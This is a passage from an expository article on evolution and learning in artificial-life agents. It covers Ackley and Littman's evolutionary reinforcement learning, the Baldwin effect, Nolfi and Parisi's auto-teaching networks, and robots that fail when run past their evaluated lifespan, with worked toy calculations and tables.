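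The figures for the evolution-only and fixed-weight populations suggest that children were exact copies of their parents, at least among fixed-weight agents. Both populations start with founders whose networks never change, so the 69-step difference between them presumably comes from their children. Mutated copies of successful parents could well do worse than exact copies, but it is hard to see why they would do worse than newcomers with random weights. If the learning-only populations also used exact copies, then their goals were inherited too, and the 61-step advantage of ERL measures what mutation and crossover added to inheritance.

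Researchers could test the lucky-founder hypothesis by giving all the founders in a trial the same random evaluation. If the hypothesis is right, many populations should die out early because none of their members has useful goals, a few should do very well, and the average should fall. A simpler check would be to record the evaluation weights of the agents still alive at step 2,000. These weights should favour food and safety much more often than the founders' weights did.

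### Agents with rules instead of neural networks

The main purpose of the 2026 experiment was to find out whether agents would survive longer if short lists of rules replaced their neural networks. Each list has two rules in a fixed order. A rule consists of a condition, which depends on a weighted sum of the agent's inputs, and a set of preferences among the four moves. The condition produces a number g between 0 and 1 instead of a strict yes or no, so learning can adjust it gradually. The first rule applies with probability g₁ and the second with probability

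(1 − g₁) × g₂

If g₁ is 0.8 and g₂ is 0.5, the first rule controls the move 80 percent of the time and the second 10 percent. (The published formulas leave the other 10 percent unassigned.)

Populations of rule-list agents with both evolution and learning survived for 1,277 steps on average, and 22.6 percent reached the 2,000-step limit. The equivalent neural populations survived for 202 fewer steps on average. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also applied a log-rank test, which compares how fast two groups die out over the whole period. If both kinds of population had faced the same risk at every step, about 2,801 neural populations would have died out within the limit, but 3,521 did.

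Populations of rule-list agents survived for an average of 1,149 steps with learning only and 1,013 with evolution only. Of the evolution-only rule-list populations, 254 reached step 2,000, compared with 92 populations of neural agents with evolution only and 133 with fixed weights. These counts, from Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's tables, contradict their statement that the evolution-only rule lists eventually fell behind both kinds of neural agent.

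The rule-list agents that learned but did not evolve outlasted the neural agents with full ERL by 74 steps. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo conclude that a better way of representing behaviour can help more than adding evolution to a neural agent. But they also replaced the evaluation network with a rule list, which lets an agent have goals that a single layer of weights can't express, such as valuing a tree only when a carnivore is near. Part of the improvement could therefore have come from better goals.

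Better goals can't fully explain why rule-list agents outlasted neural ones. Evolution-only agents never learn, so their evaluations don't affect what they do, yet among them rule-list agents still lasted 176 steps longer. Most of the benefit probably came from the rules for choosing moves. Adding evolution to learning also extended survival by 128 steps in rule-list agents, compared with 61 in neural ones. The experiment had no rule-list agents with fixed weights, so it doesn't show whether evolution without learning harmed rule lists as it seems to have harmed neural networks.

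### Settings and length of the trials

The narrow confidence intervals in the 2026 results account for random variation between trials but not for the choice of settings. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo report one learning rate and one mutation rate, both 0.05, for neural and rule-list agents alike. A rate that suits a rule list may be too high or too low for a neural network, so using the same rates doesn't make the comparison fair. With a lower mutation rate, evolution alone might have done better than the random walkers. Another 4,000 trials with the same settings would make the averages more precise but wouldn't show whether different rates would change the results.

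The short limit on run length matters most for evolution. The median ERL population died out at step 888, less than three times as long as a well-fed agent can survive without eating, so selection had little time to improve the agents' goals. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo did not examine the evaluations their agents evolved, and propose longer runs as future work. The interactions between learning and evolution that Ackley and Littman reported came from a run of more than three million steps, at least 1,500 times the limit in the 2026 experiment.

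## How inherited evaluations changed over millions of time steps

Ackley and Littman let one successful ERL population run far past their original time limit. The population eventually died out, but the run lasted more than three million steps, at least 120 times the lifespan that *Out of Control* gives for successful individuals. It probably covered many more than 120 generations, since agents have children well before they die.

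The evaluations that taught agents to find food seem to have been vital early in the run but much less important later, when agents were born with the behaviour their ancestors had to learn.

### Using gene variability to detect selection

A genome in AL is a list of weights, and reading the list doesn't reveal which weights keep agents alive. Ackley and Littman inferred this from how much each gene varied across the population. If random changes to a gene are harmful, agents with altered copies leave fewer descendants, and the gene stays much the same from one agent to the next. Biologists call such a gene conserved. If the changes are harmless, altered copies accumulate. So a gene is probably under selection if it varies little, but probably not if it varies freely.

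Molecular biologists reason about proteins in the same way. An organism with a change at an important site in a protein is less likely to survive and reproduce, as *Predicting functional divergence in protein evolution by site specific rate shifts* explains, so researchers generally expect the most important sites to change most slowly. This expectation comes from the neutral theory of molecular evolution, which holds that most of the genetic changes that become permanent are harmless ones that spread by luck. The simplest version of the theory gives the rate at which new forms of a gene replace old ones as

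k = f × μ

where μ is the mutation rate and f is the fraction of mutations that do no harm. If four out of five possible changes to a gene are harmful, f is 0.2, and the gene should change at a fifth of the speed of a gene that has no function at all.

This measures how many changes a gene can tolerate, which isn't quite the same as how important the gene is. In the invented agent from earlier, the gene for the evaluation's weight on the plant input is vital but could still vary a great deal. Unless the weight is positive, the agent will never learn to walk towards food. But when the agent has 30 percent of its energy left, it will learn to approach plants and eat them with any weight between about 0.04 and 1.4. Above 0.04, a step towards a plant raises the evaluation by more than the energy used lowers it. Below 1.4, the energy from a meal outweighs the loss of the plant from view.

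The same problem occurs in living things. Biologists who compared genes across many organisms found that a gene's importance explains only a few percent of the variation in how fast genes evolve. Low variability in AL is therefore decent evidence that selection is acting on a gene, but high variability is weaker evidence that the gene does nothing.

### Food: first learned, then inborn

Early in the run, the genes that made agents judge plants to be good were conserved, while the genes that made agents approach plants varied. Later, the approach genes became conserved and the genes for judging plants began to vary.

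The Baldwin effect explains this change. At first, agents had poor instincts about food and had to learn to approach plants. A mutation that spoiled the evaluation of plants was disastrous because the agent would then learn the wrong thing or nothing, whereas a mutation in the genes for approaching plants did little damage because learning could repair the behaviour. But an agent that approached plants from birth ate sooner than one that had to learn to do so, so mutations that made the approach inborn spread. Agents then no longer depended on a good evaluation to feed themselves.

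A toy calculation with invented numbers reproduces the reversal. The last column gives each type's number of offspring as a fraction of the best type's.

| Inborn approach to plants | Evaluation of plants | How the agent feeds | Relative offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Good | Learns to approach plants after a delay | 0.90 |
| Poor | Poor | Rarely finds food | 0.05 |
| Good | Good | Approaches plants from birth | 1.00 |
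| Good | Poor | Approaches plants from birth and seldom unlearns it | 0.99 |

If nearly all agents start in the first row, losing the good evaluation reduces an agent's offspring by 94 percent, from 0.90 to 0.05. A further mutation in its approach genes has no effect on its offspring, because it replaces one poor instinct with another. If the population has reached the third row, losing the instinct reduces an agent's offspring by 10 percent and losing the evaluation reduces them by 1 percent, so selection acts ten times as strongly on the approach genes.

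The change is also hard to undo. If a mutation spoils an agent's instinct while its evaluation is still good, the agent can recover to 0.90 by learning. After the evaluation has decayed, the same mutation takes an agent from 0.99 to 0.05. Either the instinct or the evaluation can get an agent fed, so one can decay as long as the other works. The evaluation decays because the instinct works from birth.

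It is less clear whether learning made the instinct evolve faster. *The Effect of Social Learning on Individual Learning and Evolution* (2014) cites a survey by Sznajder and colleagues, who describe when learning speeds up genetic adaptation and when it slows it down. In the toy example, learning slows it down by weakening selection for the instinct. Being born with the instinct gives an agent that can learn only 11 percent more offspring, but it gives an agent with a useless evaluation about twenty times as many. However, a population in which every agent has only 5 percent of the offspring it could have will probably die out before the right mutations appear. Learning keeps the population alive long enough for the instinct to evolve. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, by contrast, selection could not favour partial solutions until learning made them useful.

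### What one population can establish

The food result fits the Baldwin effect well, since the theory predicts both halves of the reversal and their order. But it comes from a single population, which Ackley and Littman chose because it was successful. Its agents are also related. If a hundred of them carry the same version of a gene, they may all have inherited it from one ancestor, so they aren't a hundred separate pieces of evidence that the gene is useful.

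Shared ancestry can also make a useless gene look conserved. AL agents can reproduce by cloning, which passes on the whole genome with only a few mutations. If one agent has an excellent new instinct and its descendants take over, all its other genes spread too, including those that do nothing, which biologists call hitchhiking. The population is then nearly uniform for a while, because mating breaks up these combinations only gradually. Comparing two sets of genes at the same moment, as the food result does, removes some of this problem because a takeover makes both sets uniform, but chance still affects which set starts to vary first.

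Other artificial-life researchers have accounted for chance by running a neutral copy of a simulation, sometimes called a shadow. Births and deaths happen as often as in the original, but the individuals that reproduce or die are picked at random. Any pattern that is equally common in the shadow can be explained without selection. A few dozen shadow runs of AL would show how often plant genes swap places in this way when nothing favours either set.

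Even if the Baldwin effect in this work is real, its strength is undetermined, as Melanie Mitchell and Stephanie Forrest noted in their review, *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (1994). Gene variability suggests which genes were under selection, but it doesn't show how many extra offspring agents had because of an inborn tendency to approach plants, or how much later that instinct would have evolved in agents that couldn't learn.

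A more direct test would be to save genomes from different stages of the run and raise agents from them with learning switched off. If the interpretation is right, this should make early agents much worse at finding food but have little effect on late agents. Comparing food eaten or children born would measure the strength of the effect without inferring it from variability.

The modern version of AL also cannot yet show whether the reversal is typical, because Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo stopped every trial at 2,000 steps. Ten runs of three million steps each would be enough, and computing power may be less of an obstacle than the 2,000-step limit suggests. Their 32,000 trials total about 32.5 million steps, roughly as many as those ten runs would need, although a step takes longer to compute when a population is large.

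### How good instincts protect bad goals

When instinct replaces learning, good inborn behaviour shields the evaluation from selection, and the evaluation can become worse than useless.

Suppose an agent inherits action weights that make it run from carnivores, but a mutation makes its evaluation rise when a carnivore is near. At birth it behaves exactly like its siblings, because the evaluation network doesn't choose moves. Their behavior begins to differ only once they start learning. If a carnivore gains on the mutant, the mutant's evaluation rises and it becomes more likely to repeat its last move. If the mutant gets away, its evaluation falls and it becomes less likely to repeat the move that saved it, so each escape slightly weakens its inherited tendency to run.

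The erosion affects selection only if it kills the agent or keeps it from feeding before it reproduces. An agent that meets two or three carnivores before breeding may still be running from them when it passes on the bad evaluation. Its offspring inherit the original action weights, so every generation begins with the instinct intact. Under the Lamarckian inheritance that Ackley and Littman tried elsewhere, a child would inherit its parent's eroded instinct, so the damage would build up over generations and selection would act on the bad evaluation much sooner.

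Another toy calculation shows how quickly the protection grows. Let q be the chance that the bad evaluation breaks down an agent's fear of carnivores before it reproduces, and let c be the fraction of its offspring it loses if that happens. On average, an agent with the bad evaluation loses a fraction

s = q × c

of its offspring. The table sets c at one half. The third column assumes that one birth in a hundred turns a good evaluation gene into a bad one and that no mutation ever turns it back. In a large population, the share of agents with the bad gene then settles at 0.01 / s, or reaches 100 percent if s is smaller than 0.01. The last column leaves out repeated mutation and considers a single new copy of the bad gene in a population of 100. It compares the chance that this copy eventually spreads to every agent with the chance for a harmless mutation, which is 1 in 100.

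| Chance that learning breaks the instinct before reproduction (q) | Offspring lost on average (s) | Share of agents with the bad gene | Chance of taking over, compared with a harmless mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 2.5% | Practically zero |
| 10% | 5% | 20% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 100% | 58% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 100% | 95% |

The figures in the last column come from a standard formula in population genetics. In a population of N agents with one copy of each gene, the chance that a new harmful mutation takes over is about

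(e²ˢ − 1) / (e²ᴺˢ − 1)

In every row, an agent that acts on the bad gene loses half its offspring. The rows differ only in how often agents act on it. When they do so 80 percent of the time, selection keeps the gene rare. At 1 percent, a new copy is a little over half as likely to take over as a mutation with no effect, and at 0.1 percent it spreads almost as easily as one.

The value of q depends on the agent's experience as well as its instincts. If each encounter with a carnivore has a 1 percent chance of breaking the instinct, then q after n encounters is

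1 − 0.99ⁿ

This is 1 percent after one encounter, about 10 percent after ten and about 50 percent after 70. The same gene therefore barely reduces an agent's number of offspring where carnivores are rare or agents breed early, but reduces it substantially where agents meet many carnivores before they have children. Damage after an agent's last child doesn't reduce its number of offspring, which matters for agents that live a long time.

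Shielding explains only why selection fails to remove a bad evaluation, not how the evaluation becomes common. Repeated mutation can make it common, as the third column shows, and so can chance in a small population. It can also spread if it happens to arise in an agent with unusually good instincts, because descendants can inherit both. None of these processes specifically favours a liking for carnivores, so the theory predicts that agents with reliable instincts can carry harmful evaluations, but not which ones will appear.

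Learning can also protect bad inborn behaviour from selection by keeping poorly adapted agents alive. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) examined this "hiding effect" in simulated agents that both evolve and learn. It is the reverse of shielding, in which inborn behaviour protects a bad guide to learning. The food result may involve both effects. Early in the run, learning would have protected poor approach genes, and later the improved approach genes would have protected poor evaluations of plants.

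### Useless evaluations and harmful ones

An evaluation that has stopped mattering can look the same in the genes as one that drives agents towards harm, because in both cases selection is weak and the evaluation genes vary. Suppose half the agents in a late population have a positive weight on the plant input and half have a negative one. The agents' instincts may be so strong that the weight makes no difference, or many agents may be learning to avoid food but managing to breed before they starve.

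In ERL, an inherited evaluation has no effect on learning only if its output stays constant. Even if the weight on the plant input drops to zero, an agent that values energy still treats every step that doesn't feed it as a failure. Each step towards a plant therefore weakens its habit of walking towards plants, until the last step, when it eats. Its instinct to approach plants has to withstand this weakening throughout its life.

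Whether a bad inherited evaluation causes real harm depends on how fast learning erodes the agent's good instincts. Rehearsal changes an agent most when a strong habit fails. This is useful when the evaluation is right, but a wrong evaluation quickly breaks down a good instinct. Even with identical genes, an instinct can shield a bad evaluation for many generations under a slow learning rule but for far fewer under a fast one. It is hard to tell how strong the shielding in AL should have been without the original learning rates.

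Switching learning off would also distinguish useless evaluations from harmful ones. If agents from late in the run survive equally well without learning, their evaluations have merely decayed, but if they survive longer, their evaluations are harming them. Testing agents at several ages would help, because an agent with a harmful evaluation starts out healthy and gets worse as it learns.

Both kinds of decay leave a population less able to cope with change. Evaluations that diverge from fitness have little effect while instincts are right, which in AL means while plants are food and carnivores are dangerous. If the rules changed so that plants became poisonous, agents with good evaluations of energy and health could learn to stop eating them. Agents that had come to rely on instinct would keep eating them until selection produced new instincts, and might learn from their decayed evaluations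 to eat more.

### What the extinction can and cannot reveal

Inherited evaluations can go bad, but this population's eventual extinction alone doesn't show that bad evaluations killed it. Over a long enough time, a run of bad luck will kill any finite population that depends on chance events, even if its genes stay the same. Suppose a stable population has a constant risk of extinction of one in three million per step. Such populations last three million steps on average, but about one in ten dies out in the first 300,000 steps and one in twenty is still alive after nine million. A single extinction could come from almost any point in this range, so its timing is very weak evidence of whether the agents were getting worse.

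Bad evaluations could still contribute to an extinction, because small populations are less protected against harmful mutations. In the table above, a mutation that reduced an agent's offspring by 5 percent had 0.05 percent of a harmless mutation's chance of taking over a population of 100. In a population of 20, the formula gives 33 percent. A population that shrinks for any reason therefore loses much of its protection against harmful genes, which can then make it shrink further. Biologists call this loop mutational meltdown. Through it, a small population can lose good evaluations that a large one would have kept, and then lose the instincts as well.

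Population size was also the weakness of the creatures that Ackley edited by hand. Many simulations can't show such a weakness because they keep the population size fixed. A genetic algorithm that refills every generation to 100 individuals, for example, will produce average scores indefinitely, even for a population that could not have sustained itself. Griffioen and colleagues let their population size vary, even down to zero, and remark that related work often lacks this feature.

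Finding out whether evaluations contributed to an extinction requires an experiment. Researchers could save a population's genomes from some time before it died out and restart the population from that point many times. In half of the restarts, they would replace the evaluation weights with those from the population's early, successful period and leave the action weights unchanged. If the populations with the early evaluation weights lasted much longer, the decay of the evaluations would have contributed to the extinction. If both groups died out at about the same rate, the cause would be the agents' instincts, the numbers of plants and carnivores, or bad luck.

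## Nolfi and Parisi's networks that produce their own teaching signal

An ERL agent's evaluation shows whether its last move improved its situation, but not which move it should have made. Stefano Nolfi and Domenico Parisi, of the Institute of Psychology at Italy's National Research Council, evolved a more specific teaching signal. Their agents inherit a network that produces a target for every situation, and they learn by bringing their behaviour closer to that target.

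Nolfi and Parisi presented the design in *Auto-teaching: Networks That Develop Their Own Teaching Input* (1993). Like Ackley and Littman, they started from the problem that there is no external teacher in nature, as Cosgrove-Davies and Wootters (2008) explain in *An Examination of Hypotheses Regarding Learning and Evolution*. They also had a practical reason, since engineers often don't know the right solution to a task and so can't give a network the correct outputs to learn.

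### How an auto-teaching network learns

An auto-teaching network has two sets of output units that receive the same inputs. The action units determine the agent's movements. The outputs of the teaching units serve as targets for the action units and have no direct effect on movement. The genome contains the weights of both sets. The action weights change as the agent learns, while the teaching weights stay fixed for life, like those of the evaluation network in ERL.

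Take one action unit with weights w and its teaching unit with weights W. If we leave out the output curve f, the action unit's output o and its target t are

o = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

t = W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + …

After each movement, the agent changes every action weight by

Δwⱼ = η × (t − o) × xⱼ

where η is the learning rate. This is gradient descent, which means that the weights move in the direction that reduces the squared error (t − o)² fastest. The 1993 networks also had a hidden layer of units between the inputs and the outputs, and back-propagation works out the corresponding changes for its weights.

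Suppose an action unit controls how fast the agent moves forward. Its first input is 0.5, for food at a medium distance, and its second is a constant 1. With invented action weights of 0.2 and 0.1, the output is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The teaching weights are 1.0 and 0.3, so the target is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and the error is 0.6. At a learning rate of 0.2, the first action weight rises by 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.06 and the second by 0.2 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.12. The new weights are 0.26 and 0.22. If the agent meets the same situation again, the unit's output will be 0.35, a quarter of the way from 0.2 to the target.

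This rule doesn't take into account how the movement turned out. An ERL agent compares its situation before and after a move, but an auto-teaching agent gets the same target in a given situation whether it has just found food or lost it. So any knowledge of which movements lead to food must already be in the genes.

Learning therefore has no obvious benefit for the agent. An agent that used the teaching weights to move would have produced an output of 0.8 from birth. Each adjustment brings the action weights closer to the teaching weights, and after enough varied experience the two sets would be practically equal. Learning would then only have delayed behaviour that the genome already encoded. Learning can be useful only if the agent's behaviour while it learns is itself beneficial, or if its experience is too narrow for it to copy the teaching weights completely. In the second case, agents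 with the same genes would end up with different action weights in different surroundings.

### Did auto-teaching help agents find food?

Nolfi and Parisi's agents looked for food scattered at random in a grid world. Their inputs gave the direction and distance of the nearest item, and their outputs determined the next movement. Fitness was explicitly defined as the amount of food an agent ate. The auto-teaching networks did better than networks that evolved but kept their inborn weights for life.

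Williams and Bounds challenged this result at the same conference in 1993. They analysed a similar task and found that perceptrons with a single layer of weights did better than auto-teaching networks with hidden layers. The task is linearly separable, so a weighted sum of the inputs is enough to pick the right movement. A hidden layer adds more weights to evolve without adding useful abilities. Learning may have helped the 1993 agents mainly by compensating for overly complex networks.

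But Williams and Bounds's comparison also changed two things at once, the number of layers and whether the network taught itself. Edward Robinson and John Bullinaria separated them in *Neuroevolution of Auto-Teaching Architectures* (2009) by using single-layer networks throughout. They also made the task harder by adding seasons. Each time step was a day, and a year had 600 days, with plenty of food in summer and none in winter. An agent started with 100 units of energy, the most it could store, and used one a day. A food item provided 35 units, and the agent could either eat it or bury it for later. The agent ate the item if the network's single output for this choice was above 0.2, buried it if the output was below −0.2, and did neither if it was in between. Fitness was the number of days the agent survived.

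In the first experiment, agents could sense the position of the nearest food, the time of year and their own energy. Over 20 evolutionary runs, auto-teaching made no significant difference to how long agents survived or how fast they evolved. The best agents with fixed weights buried food in summer unless winter was close or their energy was low. In winter they stood still until they were hungry, then walked to a buried item and ate it. They could do all this from birth, so learning gave no further benefit. This supports Williams and Bounds's claim that evolution can find a good fixed policy when a simple network can sense everything it needs.

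Robinson and Bullinaria then removed the inputs for season and energy. An agent standing on food always received the same inputs, so a network with fixed weights had to either bury every item or eat every item. The fixed-weight agents evolved to eat everything and survived for about 410 days. If summer lasts half the year, an agent that entered winter with a full store would survive about this long, since 300 days plus 100 days on stored energy is 400 days.

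Auto-teaching agents survived for about 450 days, a significant improvement. They were born burying food and later switched to eating it. Their changing weights acted as a clock, although no input gave them the time. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent's output on food starts at −1, its target is +1, and learning closes 1 percent of the gap every day. After k days the output is

1 − 2 × 0.99ᵏ

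The output rises above −0.2 on day 51, so the agent stops burying food. The output passes 0.2 on day 92, and the agent starts eating with about eight days of energy left. Evolution can adjust the timing by changing the starting weight, the target or the learning rate.

The gain of forty days was small, however, only slightly more than the energy in one buried item provides. The agents also switched only once in their lives, so they could not start burying again the next summer. Robinson and Bullinaria suggest that the inputs probably held too little information for the agents to do better. The rule also appears to limit them, because an output that approaches a fixed target from one side crosses each threshold only once.

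In the last experiment, evolution set a separate learning rate for every weight. This increased the genome from 19 numbers to 27, compared with nine for a network with fixed weights. The agents switched between burying and eating many times, and they regularly reached the simulation's limit of 5,000 days, more than eight years. They buried food only in summer, but otherwise their choices between the two looked random.

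Robinson and Bullinaria found that the mechanism differed from run to run, with different weights fixed in different agents. One plausible explanation is that an agent with some frozen weights can never copy its teaching network completely. Some error always remains on some inputs, so the other weights keep shifting as the agent's surroundings change. Winter changes the inputs even for an agent that can't sense the season, because the only food left is what it has buried.

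These experiments make the case for auto-teaching narrower than it looked in 1993. Auto-teaching helped when agents had to change their behaviour during life and could not sense when to do so. Even then, learning may not be the only solution. Robinson and Bullinaria expect that a fixed network with a built-in timer or oscillator could survive as long. Nolfi and Floreano mention a similar case in *Learning and Evolution*, in which Yamauchi and Beer evolved networks that seemed to learn by reinforcement although their weights never changed. Activity circulating inside those networks served as memory.

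### Robots in dark and bright arenas

Auto-teaching can also help when the right behaviour depends on where an agent is born. In *Learning to Adapt to Changing Environments in Evolving Neural Networks* (1996), Nolfi and Parisi showed this with simulated Khepera robots, small two-wheeled machines with infrared sensors. Each robot had to find a target in a walled arena of 60 by 20 centimetres. It couldn't sense the target, so it did best by exploring as much of the arena as possible.

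The walls were dark in some generations and bright in others. A robot's sensors responded to dark walls only within about one centimetre, but to bright walls within six. Even a weak signal in a dark arena therefore meant that the robot was about to hit a wall, whereas a robot that turned away at every weak signal in a bright arena would leave the edges unexplored. A network with fixed weights had to compromise between the two environments.

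Robots that taught themselves outperformed robots with fixed weights, and each did better in the kind of arena where it had learned. The same genes could produce two behaviours because the sensors were more active in bright arenas (0.24 on average) than in dark ones (0.11). The teaching units also received these inputs, so they produced different targets and the action weights changed differently.

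*Learning and Evolution* describes several tests of where the evolved skill was stored. When Nolfi and Parisi replaced a robot's inherited action weights with random ones, it explored badly for its whole life, even though learning steadily reduced its error. When they randomized the teaching weights instead, learning destroyed whatever ability the robot had at birth. They also connected the teaching units directly to the wheels, and the robots again did significantly worse.

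That last test shows that the teaching network did not contain the complete behaviour for the action network to copy. The robots explored well only when their action weights had started at the right values and moved partway towards the targets. Selection depended on how the robots performed over a life of fixed length, so it did not influence how the weights would change if a robot kept running after that.

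The auto-teaching robots' first movements also helped them learn. Before any learning, these robots explored worse than robots from the fixed-weight population, but their movements made the sensor readings from dark and bright arenas differ more, which made it easier to learn a separate behaviour for each. Evolution had apparently favoured inborn behaviour that produced useful experience over behaviour that found the target.

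In a student project, Cosgrove-Davies and Wootters tried to reproduce the advantage of learning in a simulation of a larger robot, the Pioneer, but found no significant benefit in either kind of arena. Their learning robots behaved more and more erratically the longer they went without finding the target. However, the robots could hardly move around the dark arena until the students extended the range of the robots' sensors, and they behaved differently when the simulator ran at different speeds. The project is therefore weak evidence against the original result, but it suggests that the benefit depends on details of the robot and the arena.

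### Why the best target was not the desired response

In *Good teaching inputs do not correspond to desired responses in ecological neural networks* (1994), Nolfi and Parisi had already used an evolutionary method to select the teaching inputs for networks that were learning a desired output, X. They found that a teaching input different from X worked better for obtaining X than X itself, which one would expect evolution to select.

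The explanation depends on what they call an ecological network, one that acts in an environment and so partly determines its own inputs. In ordinary supervised learning, the experimenter chooses the training examples, and a wrong output has no effect on which example comes next. But if a new target makes a network-controlled agent turn left more often, the agent will see more of whatever lies to the left and learn from it.

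A teaching input to such a network therefore both corrects the response, by bringing the output closer to the target, and changes the agent's behaviour, which changes the experience it later learns from. A target of X is best for correcting the response, but another target may lead to better experience. Nolfi and Parisi concluded that the evolved teaching inputs were a compromise between the two.

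An invented example shows how this can work. An agent searches for moving prey at a speed v between 0 and 1. On each step it meets prey with probability 0.1 × v, because a faster agent covers more ground. But a faster agent also overshoots more often, so a skilled agent catches only a fraction 1 − v of the prey it meets. Its catch per step is

0.1 × v × (1 − v)

A skilled agent catches the most prey at a speed of 0.5, the desired response. A beginner catches only a fifth as much at any speed and becomes skilled after meeting prey 40 times. The agent lives for 1,500 steps. The example assumes that the agent adopts its target speed at once, to keep the two effects separate.

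| Target speed | Steps until skilled | Prey caught as a beginner | Prey caught once skilled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for life | 800 | 4.0 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| 0.6 for life | 667 | 3.2 | 20.0 | 23.2 |
| 0.8 for life | 500 | 1.6 | 16.0 | 17.6 |
| 0.8 until skilled, then 0.5 | 500 | 1.6 | 25.0 | 26.6 |

If the target has to stay the same for life, 0.6 is better than 0.5. With a target of 0.6, the agent moves a little too fast at every age, but it meets prey more often and becomes skilled 133 steps earlier. A target of 0.8 gives it even more practice but does too much harm later. The best plan in the table starts with the exaggerated target and changes to the correct one when the agent no longer needs the practice.

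Nolfi and Parisi found the same order when they allowed the evolved teaching inputs to change during learning. Early in learning, the inputs were weighted more toward changing the network's experience, and later toward bringing its output closer to the target.

A short life could also favour a target other than X simply because the output has too little time to reach its target. Suppose an output starts at 0 and closes a tenth of the gap to its target on each step. After ten steps towards a target of 0.5, it has reached only 0.33, but a target of 0.77 would have brought it to 0.5. An exaggerated target can therefore make up for slow learning, even in a network that has no influence on its inputs. Researchers could test the two explanations by using the evolved targets to train a second network on a fixed list of inputs. The targets should lose their advantage there if they work by changing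 the network's inputs, but keep it if they only make up for slow learning.

The 1994 result complicates the idea of divergence, because an evolved signal can disagree with the best behaviour in a situation and still raise fitness through what the agent learns. In the invented example, a target of 0.8 ranks speeds wrongly for a skilled agent, and anyone who looked only at adult behaviour would call it a mistake. Yet an agent that starts with this target catches more prey over its life than one that aims for the correct speed from birth. The liking for carnivores that good instincts can shield in AL is very different, because it lowers fitness whenever it affects behaviour. To tell a useful disagreement from a harmful one, a researcher would have to replace the evolved signal with the supposedly correct one and compare how agents do over whole lives.

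### Learning without an inherited evaluation

Evolution can make learning useful even when agents don't inherit a signal for what to learn. Nolfi, Jeffrey Elman and Parisi demonstrated this in *Learning and Evolution in Neural Networks* (1994) with agents that evolved to find food but learned to predict what they would sense next. Each agent learned by comparing its prediction with its actual inputs one step later, so the environment supplied the correct answer. The agents received no signal about food during life, and the number of items they ate affected only which of them became parents.

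Each agent's network received the angle and distance of the nearest food and the agent's planned movement. It output the next movement and a prediction of the food's angle and distance after the planned movement. Back-propagation adjusted the weights that led to the prediction, including those into the hidden layer. The movement outputs used the same hidden layer, so learning to predict also changed how the agent moved.

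After a few generations, agents became better at finding food as they learned to predict. Average fitness, but not peak fitness, also increased more over the generations than in populations that didn't learn. At birth, later agents predicted no better than the first generation, but they learned to predict better from the same experience.

Nolfi and colleagues explain this by what they call dynamic correlation. Two newborn agents can be equally good at finding food but have different weights. As they learn to predict, both agents' weights change, but the changes might improve only one agent's movements. That agent eats more over its life and has more offspring, so evolution gradually selects starting weights from which learning to predict also improves foraging.

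Inman Harvey proposed a different explanation. Mutation moves the weights of a well-evolved population away from good values, and retraining a disturbed network often restores some of its old ability, even if the new training task is unrelated. On this account, learning helps by repairing the damage from mutation, whether or not it has shaped evolution. If so, learning to predict should also help agents from a population that evolved without it, because mutation has disturbed their weights too. Nolfi tested this, and *Learning and Evolution* reports that those agents became significantly worse at finding food. This counts strongly against repair as the main cause.

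The benefit may not extend to more realistic worlds. In another student project, Nayak and Fox's *Learning and Evolution in a Continuous Environment*, simulated robots collected pucks in a circular arena where they could move freely. Learning to predict gave them no overall advantage. The best robots without learning collected about ten pucks on average, compared with about nine for the best learners. The project compared only two small populations over 50 generations, and software crashes interrupted the runs. But the best robot from each population did much better when learning was on or off as it had been during that robot's evolution. This agrees with Nolfi's reply to Harvey, since learning helped only the robot whose ancestors had learned.

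Peter Todd and Geoffrey Miller (1991) studied a simpler kind of learning, in which agents learn which things go together. Their simulated creatures live underwater in one of two feeding patches and decide whether to eat the substances that float past. Some are food and some are poison. In one patch food is red and poison is green, and in the other the colours are reversed, so evolution can't build in a preference for one colour. After eating, the creatures receive no feedback that would let them tell food from poison.

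The creatures can also smell. Food smells the same in both patches, but water currents make smell unreliable. Evolution can therefore give a creature an inborn tendency to eat things that smell like food, along with a connection from colour to eating that changes by Hebbian learning. This kind of learning strengthens connections between units that are active at the same time. In a patch where food is red, the smell of food usually triggers eating when red is in view, so red gradually comes to trigger eating as well.

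If smell is right 75 percent of the time, a creature that relies on smell alone will misjudge about one item in four, however long it lives. Colour is reliable, but the creature has to learn which colour means food. It can do this by combining its experience of many items, because the errors in smell tend to cancel out. After 11 items, it has about a 97 percent chance of working out the right colour. Todd and Miller found that evolution and Hebbian learning together did better than either alone.

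In a companion chapter in *Connectionist Models* (1991), edited by Touretzky, Elman and colleagues, Miller and Todd argue that this kind of learning lets a genome rely on regularities in the world instead of encoding every fact. Newly hatched birds, for example, treat the first large moving thing they see as their parent. The genome doesn't need to describe the parent's appearance, because the first such thing is almost always the parent. The underwater creatures' genes don't need to specify the colour of food for the same reason, but the creatures still depend on an inherited response to smell. If mutation reversed that response, the same learning rule would teach them to eat whichever colour was poisonous.

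## Learning that outlasts the tested lifespan or works against reproduction

Nolfi and Parisi scored their auto-teaching robots over a life of fixed length, but the design lets a robot keep learning after that life ends. Godzik, Schoenauer and Sebag evolved similar robots in simulation for *Robustness in the long run* (2004), and when they kept the robots running for 100 times as long, most began crashing into walls.

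### Robots that ran past the end of the test

The robots had the same task as in 1996, finding a target they could not sense, and the walls changed colour every generation. A robot's life lasted ten epochs. In each one, the robot and the target started at random positions, and the robot had up to 500 time steps to reach the target. It scored 500 minus the number of steps it took. If it hit a wall, the epoch ended and it scored nothing. Explicit fitness was the total over the ten epochs, and the best robots reached about 2,500.

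Godzik and colleagues then ran the best robots for 1,000 epochs with learning still switched on. On average, each robot hit a wall in 400 of them. The most reliable robot crashed 142 times, starting only after about 300 epochs, but it seldom found the target after the first ten. Another robot started crashing right after the tenth epoch.

In the doctoral thesis *Approches évolutionnaires pour la robotique modulaire et anticipatoire*, Godzik (2005) followed the best robots from twelve evolutionary runs for 50,000 epochs. Eight began crashing within the first 50 epochs, while the other four hardly ever hit a wall.

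| Approximate fitness over ten epochs | Robots | Began crashing within 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 5 | 4 |
| 2,000 | 3 | 1 |
| 1,500 | 3 | 2 |
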